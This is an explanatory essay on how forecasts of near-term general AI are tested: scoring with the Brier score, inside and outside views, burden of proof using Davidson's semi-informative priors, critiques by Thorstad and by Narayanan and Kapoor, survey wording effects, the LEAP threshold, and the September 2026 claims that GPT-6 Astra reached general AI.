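# Structured adversarial methods for testing forecasts of near-term general AI

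## Forecasts of near-term general AI and why they are tested by argument

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. A forecast of near-term general AI is a claim that such a system will exist within a few years. A complete forecast has a threshold that the system must reach, a date, a probability, and any conditions, such as nobody deliberately slowing the work down. Older predictions seldom had all of these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes them as mostly informal, with fuzzy targets that nobody tracked.

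Estimates of when general AI will arrive differ by decades. The RAND review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the forecast for general AI in early 2026 was about 2033, though the threshold was lower than in many definitions. Some leaders of AI companies expected general AI within one to four years.

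By November 2026, the people who expected general AI to arrive early had moved their dates even closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

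Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, discussed these dates later that month with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that such a loop produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's estimate is lower, but a 20% chance of such a drastic change within about two years is still a bold forecast.

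### Scoring a probability

The usual grade for a probability forecast is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question the forecaster states a probability p. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared gap between them, averaged over n questions:

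B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the "no" outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating or hedging worsens her expected score.

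The forecasts by Kokotajlo and Erdil are an example, with 0.6 standing in for Kokotajlo's "more than 50%". If the explosion comes before 2029, Kokotajlo scores 0.16 and Erdil 0.64. If it does not, Kokotajlo scores 0.36 and Erdil 0.04. One of them scores better either way, but the result would be weak evidence about whose judgement was better, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

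Weather forecasters avoid this problem by making many forecasts. The Weather Bureau staff who tested the score were forecasting rain for six-hour periods, so results accumulated quickly. Brier could compare the probabilities stated in 85 forecasts with how often it rained and conclude that the forecaster should adjust their probability scale.

### Why scoring falls short for general AI

General AI can arrive only once, if at all, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the natural substitute, a record on other questions, carries over well, because a person can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a given test next year but badly calibrated on a vaguer question about the next decade. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while skilled forecasters usually don't know the technology. The RAND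 review found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

Forecasters also use the same words for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines, including the first system with a certain ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the moment when human decisions stop mattering. These could be years apart, and under a loose enough definition, general AI may already exist.

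Forecasts of near-term general AI change before anyone can check them against the outcome. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later the whole team thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. The biggest single reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Intermediate results like this give some early feedback, and this one showed that the model had predicted too slow a pace. It did not settle what to expect next, and Mowshowitz,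 who considered the same report, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Events may never show whether some forecasts were right. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its publishers call for a slowdown. If that happens, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody would know whether one would have been built otherwise.

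Forecasters may also have a stake in their forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues note, and investors in AI may want to push prediction markets in their favor. But a stake alone is not a good reason to dismiss a forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters, who had top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical forecasting tournaments, were among those who had underestimated progress most.

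If it is too early to judge the forecasts by their outcomes, people can still examine the forecasters' definitions, their evidence and the reasoning that connects the two. This is why people test these forecasts by argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The inside view and the outside view

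Much of the argument is between two ways of reasoning about the future. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across the distinction in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that after about a year of work he asked each member to write down privately how long the draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

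The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from details of their own case such as the number of chapters and the time the first ones had taken. Fox's answer supplied the outside view, which starts from how often events of a given kind have happened in the past (the base rate). *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because that view ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Fox knew the history of the other teams, but his private estimate was as optimistic as everybody else's until somebody asked him about them.

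For general AI, the inside view means reasoning from how AI works and how AI research gets done. Lifland and colleagues, for example, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI had automated, and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. People who doubt early arrival also use the inside view. Erdil's main doubt is that the evidence is too thin to be confident that AIs working with a fixed pool of computing power could keep making AI research more efficient by many orders of magnitude.

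An outside view needs a class of similar cases, and its forecast depends mostly on which class is chosen, because different classes give conflicting base rates. One candidate is earlier general-purpose technologies. According to research cited in the RAND review, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. This suggests that the economic effects of general AI, at least, may be slow to arrive. Another candidate is past predictions of general AI, which tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, although the dataset behind that finding is small. People who expect early arrival can cite a third class, recent forecasts of AI progress, most of which Todd found too slow.

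Kahneman called the close match in the textbook case a fluke. He defended the outside view because a well-chosen reference class gives the forecaster a rough starting point to adjust for the particular case. People who disagree about general AI disagree about both the starting point and the adjustment. The vocabulary can make this disagreement worse. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people used the term for many things besides counting similar cases, and recommended dropping it. Below, "outside view" means only reasoning from base rates.

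### The methods

Six methods organise this kind of disagreement. They differ in what participants must contribute and in what each method produces.

| Method | What people do | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured expert elicitation | Experts give private estimates, see feedback and revise | A precise question and a panel | Individual probabilities, reasons and often a pooled estimate |
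| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents agree on questions or tests that could settle their dispute | Two camps willing to work together | Shared questions, with each camp's probabilities |
| Debate | Speakers argue opposing answers before a judge or audience | A disputed question and a speaker for each side | Arguments on record, sometimes a verdict or a vote |
| Devil's advocacy | One person argues against a view, whether or not they reject it | A view that a group already holds | Objections for the group to answer |
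| Red teaming | A group looks for the weaknesses of a plan, model or judgement | A forecast and, ideally, its data and code | A list of faults, with some idea of how much each matters |
| Prizes | A sponsor pays for the best criticism or rival forecast | A public forecast, money and judging rules | Critiques or alternatives, and the judges' choice among them |

Several of these methods are already used on AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people on a related question, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* is a moderated debate between Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor who expects AI to stay controllable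 and to reshape society slowly. The publishers of *AI 2027* invited readers to counter their scenario and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Red teaming looks less developed. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models or look for errors in their code, and recommend that they do so.

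Kahneman's private poll, a small elicitation, illustrates a limit of the method. Writing the estimates down separately kept the members from copying one another but could not protect them from a mistake they all shared.

### Three different goals

People who set up these exercises may want to make forecasts more accurate, find out where people disagree, or change somebody's mind. These goals are easy to confuse, but a method can do well on one and fail on the others.

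Averaging two forecasts can improve accuracy without improving anyone's understanding, because the average doesn't show why the forecasters disagree. The stand-in figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil, 0.6 and 0.2, average to 0.4. If the event happens, the squared error of this pooled forecast is 0.36, while the two men's squared errors average 0.40. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. The pooled forecast's error is lower by 0.04 in both cases because the gain always equals the square of half the distance between the two forecasts.

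Finding the disagreement means looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what one or both sides believe about the main dispute. Erdil named one when he said that he and Kokotajlo differed most in how much they believed in an explosion driven by software alone. Knowing this doesn't change either man's probability, but both of them, and anyone listening, can now see which evidence to watch for. By this standard, an exercise can succeed even if neither side changes its forecast.

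Changing minds is the hardest of the three to interpret. Two people may converge because one heard a good argument or because one got tired, and the final numbers look the same. A failure to converge is just as ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier project that brought superforecasters and subject experts together, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. One side may have been stubborn, or the arguments may have been too weak to move a reasonable person.

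People may accept good evidence and still change their plans very little. Kahneman's team had just heard from their own expert that projects like theirs often failed and never took less than seven years. They talked it over for a few minutes and carried on as before. By the time the book was ready, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school used it.

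## Who carries the burden of proof

People who disagree about a forecast often disagree first about who bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof is the rule, stated or assumed, about which side must produce evidence, and how much, before others accept its claim. As a rule of thumb, many people demand very good arguments for the claim that general AI will arrive soon, because it sounds wild.

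Holden Karnofsky examined this reaction, which he had also had himself, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had produced several of the reports he drew on. He wrote about "transformative AI", in particular AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, so he was mostly defending forecasts over decades rather than claims that it would arrive within a few years.

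### Karnofsky's reasons for a lower standard

Karnofsky suggests that when a claim seems too wild but has no obvious flaw, the listener usually has in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. If somebody says their startup will be the next Google, the natural reply is that there may be millions of startups and almost none turn out like Google. This gives a starting probability, which further evidence can raise. Karnofsky went through several such starting probabilities for transformative AI and asked how low each one really is.

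One argument about the burden of proof concerns history as a whole. Karnofsky thought there was a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century ever, largely because of AI. But if civilisation lasts billions of years, the starting chance for any one century is below 1 in 10 million. He replies that a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, if it ever comes, could well begin within the next 100,000 years, which raises the chance for a given century to about 1 in 1,000. That is still about a hundred times too low for his claim, so he lists ways in which this century is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI research is less than a century old.

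Another reason to doubt forecasts of near-term transformative AI is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, while transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky answers that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one model projecting this acceleration forward reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He admits that the model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. He also calls the objection reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

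Repeated wrong predictions of human-level AI would be a reason to distrust the latest one. To assess this record, Karnofsky relies on a review of past forecasts, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was more about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this reading, the record contains one clear failure rather than many.

Broader objections are that most people who say their cause is hugely important are wrong, and that no expert consensus supports the claim that this could be the most important century. Karnofsky finds these too general, because people who did live in the most important century would wrongly conclude otherwise if they dismissed all such claims. This is a good argument against a standard that no realistic evidence could meet, but not against starting with a low probability that evidence can raise.

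### Putting a number on the burden

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a given starting probability demands. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 20 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 just to reach even odds.

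Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out prior odds for general AI from very little information. He defines general AI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, and has heard only how much effort has gone into the field and that it has not yet succeeded.

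Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a chance for the first year, written 1/γ, and lowers it with each failure. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is:

E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/v)

Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes. It controls how quickly the estimate falls, and he mostly sets it to 1. With γ = 2 the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. But Laplace's rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson thinks this is absurd for an ambitious research project, and his central choice for the first-year chance is 1 in 300.

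Suppose that 70 years have passed without success, which is the position at the end of 2026 if no existing system meets the threshold. The chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 1 in 370, so the chance of failure is 369/370. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 370/371, and so on. The chance that all ten years fail is:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

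The terms in between cancel, so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. The prior odds are 10 to 369, so evidence must favour the claim by about 37 to 1 to bring the odds to even.

This burden is heavy but can be met with three independent pieces of evidence, each a little over three times as probable if general AI is coming within the decade as it would be otherwise. Finding independent evidence is the hard part. For example, a record test score, a trend line that includes the score, and a forecaster's new date based on the trend line are close to being one piece of evidence.

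Forecasts with shorter deadlines need stronger evidence. Over two years, the same prior gives a probability of 2/371, about 0.5%, and raising that to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 185 to 1. A forecaster who expects general AI within a couple of years therefore needs evidence roughly five times as strong as one who expects it within ten.

Davidson's prior excludes all evidence about how AI works and what it can do, so that evidence belongs in the likelihood ratio. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI systems were far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research. Progress since then has outpaced most forecasts, as Todd's check showed, so anyone who uses the prior now has to reassess that evidence.

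### How the starting point changes the answer

The first-year chance matters more than any other input, and Davidson had only weak evidence for it. The table shows the results of his formula for several first-year chances, each with 70 failed years and one virtual success.

| First-year chance | Where the value comes from | Chance in the next 10 years | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
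| 1 in 2 | Laplace's rule | 12.3% | 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 50 | Optimistic estimate from technologies that scientific fields set out to build | 7.8% | 12 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | Top of Davidson's preferred range | 5.6% | 17 to 1 |
| 1 in 170 | How often mathematicians settle notable conjectures | 4.0% | 24 to 1 |
| 1 in 300 | Davidson's central choice | 2.6% | 37 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bottom of his preferred range | 0.9% | 107 to 1 |
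| 1 in 3,000 | Lowest value he thinks anyone could easily defend | 0.3% | 307 to 1 |

Davidson thinks the most relevant reference class is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tries to adjust for the failures the list leaves out. The data on mathematical conjectures are better, but he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building general AI.

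The long record of failure to build general AI lowers the chance of success soon only slightly. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance for the first decade of AI research would have been 3.2%. After seventy years of failure, the chance for the next decade would still be 2.6%. Someone who thinks general AI is very unlikely soon can't justify that view just by pointing out that researchers have tried since 1956. They also need a reason to have expected, before anyone started, that it would take many centuries.

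Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of effort. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both have grown fast, so recent years contain many more trials. From 2020, his central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. Weighing these together with some chance that general AI is impossible, he put the overall chance at 8%, or 4.6% if general AI had not arrived by 2025. On the lower figure, anyone forecasting arrival by 2036 starts with odds of about 21 to 1 against them.

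A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the prior useless because general AI has no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to assign to one. Davidson doesn't claim that research is a series of identical trials. He compared his method with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two agreed within a factor of two. That agreement helps justify the shape of the model but not the choice of first-year probability, which he admits is highly subjective.

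Another worry is that the method would give substantial odds to absurd goals, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different for alchemy, which has a much longer history of failure, no serious scientific field working on it and a higher chance of being impossible. Human brains, by contrast, show that general intelligence is possible.

### The case for making the forecaster supply the model

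Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, places a heavy burden of proof on a different claim, that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He calls a claim "extraordinary" if it has a low prior probability, so his demand for extraordinary evidence fits the Bayesian form above.

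He gives several reasons for a low prior. Good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Each billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. Eliminating nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time makes it only ten times faster. Physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms also constrain progress. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

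Thorstad then asks whether defenders of the hypothesis have overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can produce a large improvement in what they design, giving the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing compared with an average person. Thorstad objects that this single example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

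Thorstad's objection is strong against an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against general AI itself. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objection therefore matters more to forecasts that depend on greater acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times for Anthropic, which is far from the growth he disputes, but what they expect to follow a superhuman AI researcher is closer to it.

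*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends this middle ground. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. According to the Into AI Safety podcast *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad has complained that people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. Retreating is fine in itself, since a weaker claim has a higher prior and needs less evidence. It becomes a problem if people defend the weak version but still draw conclusions that only the strong one supports.

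Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, place the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break with history. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect the effects of AI to be slow but not small. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation, and emphasises the large gap between AI models and useful products.

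They are also sceptical of putting numbers on AI risk. They argue that a well-grounded probability comes either from a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. In their view AI risk has neither, so the published figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They were writing about catastrophe, but most probabilities for the arrival of general AI would fail the same test.

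Kokotajlo's group quoted this argument at length and answered it in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a risk that people can reasonably estimate. Yet on Metaculus the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Kokotajlo's group concludes that AI is a harder case of the same kind. This seems only partly right to me, because nuclear war has at least one precedent and general AI has none, which may be more than a difference of degree.

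The AI Futures Project also denies that it is predicting a sudden break, since growth in its model is smooth but extremely fast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Both replies weaken the argument from history, but neither gives a reason to expect fast growth. For that, the group points to its published models of when AI will start improving itself and how far this will go. It has therefore supplied a model, as its critics ask, though such models still lack systematic outside checks.

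### Believing a forecast and preparing for it

A person can think general AI unlikely within ten years and still think it worth preparing for. Suppose preparation costs C and would prevent harm worth H if general AI arrived. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability of arrival, p, is greater than C/H. At Davidson's 2.6%, which doesn't include evidence from AI itself, preparation is worthwhile if it would prevent harm worth more than about 38 times its cost. If the threshold for action is 10%, reaching it from 2.6% takes evidence about 4 times as likely if general AI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Reaching 50% takes evidence about 37 times as likely.

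Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, responds similarly to a sceptic who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. He agrees that the discussion of AI forecasts is small, homogeneous and insular. But he argues that transformative AI might arrive before a mature field of experts exists, and that ideas tend to attract serious critics only once people take them seriously. He also thinks that someone who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on a hugely important problem, and he would accept some risk of self-delusion to avoid that.

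Open Philanthropy had asked outside experts to review many of its reports, and Karnofsky thought his view survived those reviews. He acknowledged that this test could miss the best counterarguments, because the people who have them may find the subject too silly to engage with.

The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough H justifies almost any spending. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss the unequal consequences of preparing too late and too early. The argument for planning around early arrival is that being unprepared could mean dangerous systems without safeguards, while preparing too soon mostly means paying early for useful things such as technical expertise and better testing. The argument against is that preparation can also do harm, since badly designed rules can protect large companies from startups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research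 whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so people easily underrate them.

Sarma and colleagues favour measures that help no matter when general AI arrives, such as government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways to track progress. For security, they would assume the earlier plausible dates, since a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Governments can base jobs policy on observed effects, but they need to build the capacity for retraining and unemployment support beforehand. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if general AI will arrive soon, so Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state that assumption and revisit it.

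The AI Futures Project's main example of misplacing the burden of proof is the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who doubted that very bad outcomes were likely because the world seldom changes so quickly. The AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess instead of assuming that uncertainty meant safety. It concedes that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. Its argument therefore supports weighing uncertain risks, but is not evidence of how often such warnings come true.

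### Does either side apply a double standard?

Each side accuses the other, with some justification, of demanding more rigour than it offers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a reference class or a precise model before they trust a probability of AI catastrophe. But their own expectation of slow change relies on a reference class of earlier general-purpose technologies, and the two sides disagree about whether AI belongs in it. The AI Futures Project also complains that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability and a date for transformative AI. They did make narrower predictions, such as that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

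The AI Futures Project demands stronger evidence for claims about limits on AI than for claims about growth. It rejects the assumption that AI's ability to learn from little data will stop at the human level, because it sees no reason why it should. That is fair, but the absence of a known limit is not evidence that AI will pass the human level within the group's window of two to ten years. Thorstad makes the same point about explosive growth, arguing that it is not enough to show that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

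Both sides also choose growth trends that suit their arguments. The AI Futures Project picks a virus that kept spreading. Thorstad picks world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous model from 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026, but the growth slowed instead. One example of each kind provides little evidence about AI. A fairer test would be to collect many fast-growing trends and count how often they continued for as long as the forecast requires.

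Thorstad's argument from computer chips has a similar weakness. He cites an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014 as evidence of diminishing returns. Yet the number of transistors on the best chips kept doubling throughout that period because companies put in vastly more money and labour. Thorstad considers that increase unsustainable, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could supply the extra labour, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

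Under Bayes' rule, sceptics must also justify their forecasts. If the prior chance of general AI within ten years is 2.6%, someone who puts it at 0.3% needs evidence of about 9 to 1 against, or a reason to start from a first-year chance near 1 in 3,000.

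## What would count as evidence of general AI

Evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim only if people agree on what the claim is. To make "general AI is near" a question somebody can decide, the organisers of an exercise need a threshold and a date, as in any complete forecast, along with a definition of the work the AI must do and a judge to decide whether a system has passed. If any of these is missing, both sides can look at the same system and conclude that they were right.

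### How wording changes the answer

The survey behind the 2047 estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shows how much wording matters. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question, answered by 1,714 people, was about HLMI, which covers every task. Another, answered by 774, was the same question about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Both told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

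Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The combined forecasts give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037. This gap is hard to justify. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

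Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and whichever job the respondent thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read the question about occupations that way too, although the survey told them to ignore adoption.

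The format of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for a probability at each. They gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the number of years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the format probably explains nearly all of the difference. Counting from 2023, the forecasts are 2057 and 2040, and the published 2047 combines them.

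A ten-year difference between two differently worded forecasts is therefore weak evidence about what the forecasters believe. The 13-year drop in the HLMI estimate between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of a change of mind, because the two surveys were very similar.

### A more exact test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey counts a commercially available system as general AI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel itself decides whether this standard has been met, so respondents forecast whether more than half of the panelists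 will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
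| Availability | Feasible to build | Feasible to build | On sale |
| Judge | None | None | A majority of panelists |
| Experts' 50% date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 |

LEAP compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025. Without a fixed year, the threshold would rise as professionals used AI to get better at their jobs.

The test's weak point is its reliance on a panel's judgment. Nobody has a full list of the useful tasks in every office job, so nobody can run the test directly. Asking panelists for their opinion avoids this problem, but each can apply their own standard, and the panel's membership could change a great deal by 2050. The institute is also not entirely consistent about the threshold. A footnote to the same article describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating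 the 90th percentile.

The LEAP threshold is easier than HLMI in most ways. The AI doesn't have to wire a house, can fail at one task in ten and can cost more than a person. It is harder in that the AI must beat very good professionals and be on sale. The LEAP experts still gave a slightly later date than the HLMI date, even though they answered two and a half years further into a period of rapid progress.

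The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so accounting for this condition alone moves the date from 2050 to roughly 2057. This is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

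### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached general AI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

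Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman could have used his own company's definition. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had publicly defined general AI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

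The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found no generally accepted test for general AI, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed tests. For the imitation game, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models.

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an AI has to work out the goal and the rules without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

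Both scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do, since a person taking the test would also remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. If somebody had set a pass mark of 90% without naming a harness, Astra would have passed with one and failed with the other. ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is general AI.

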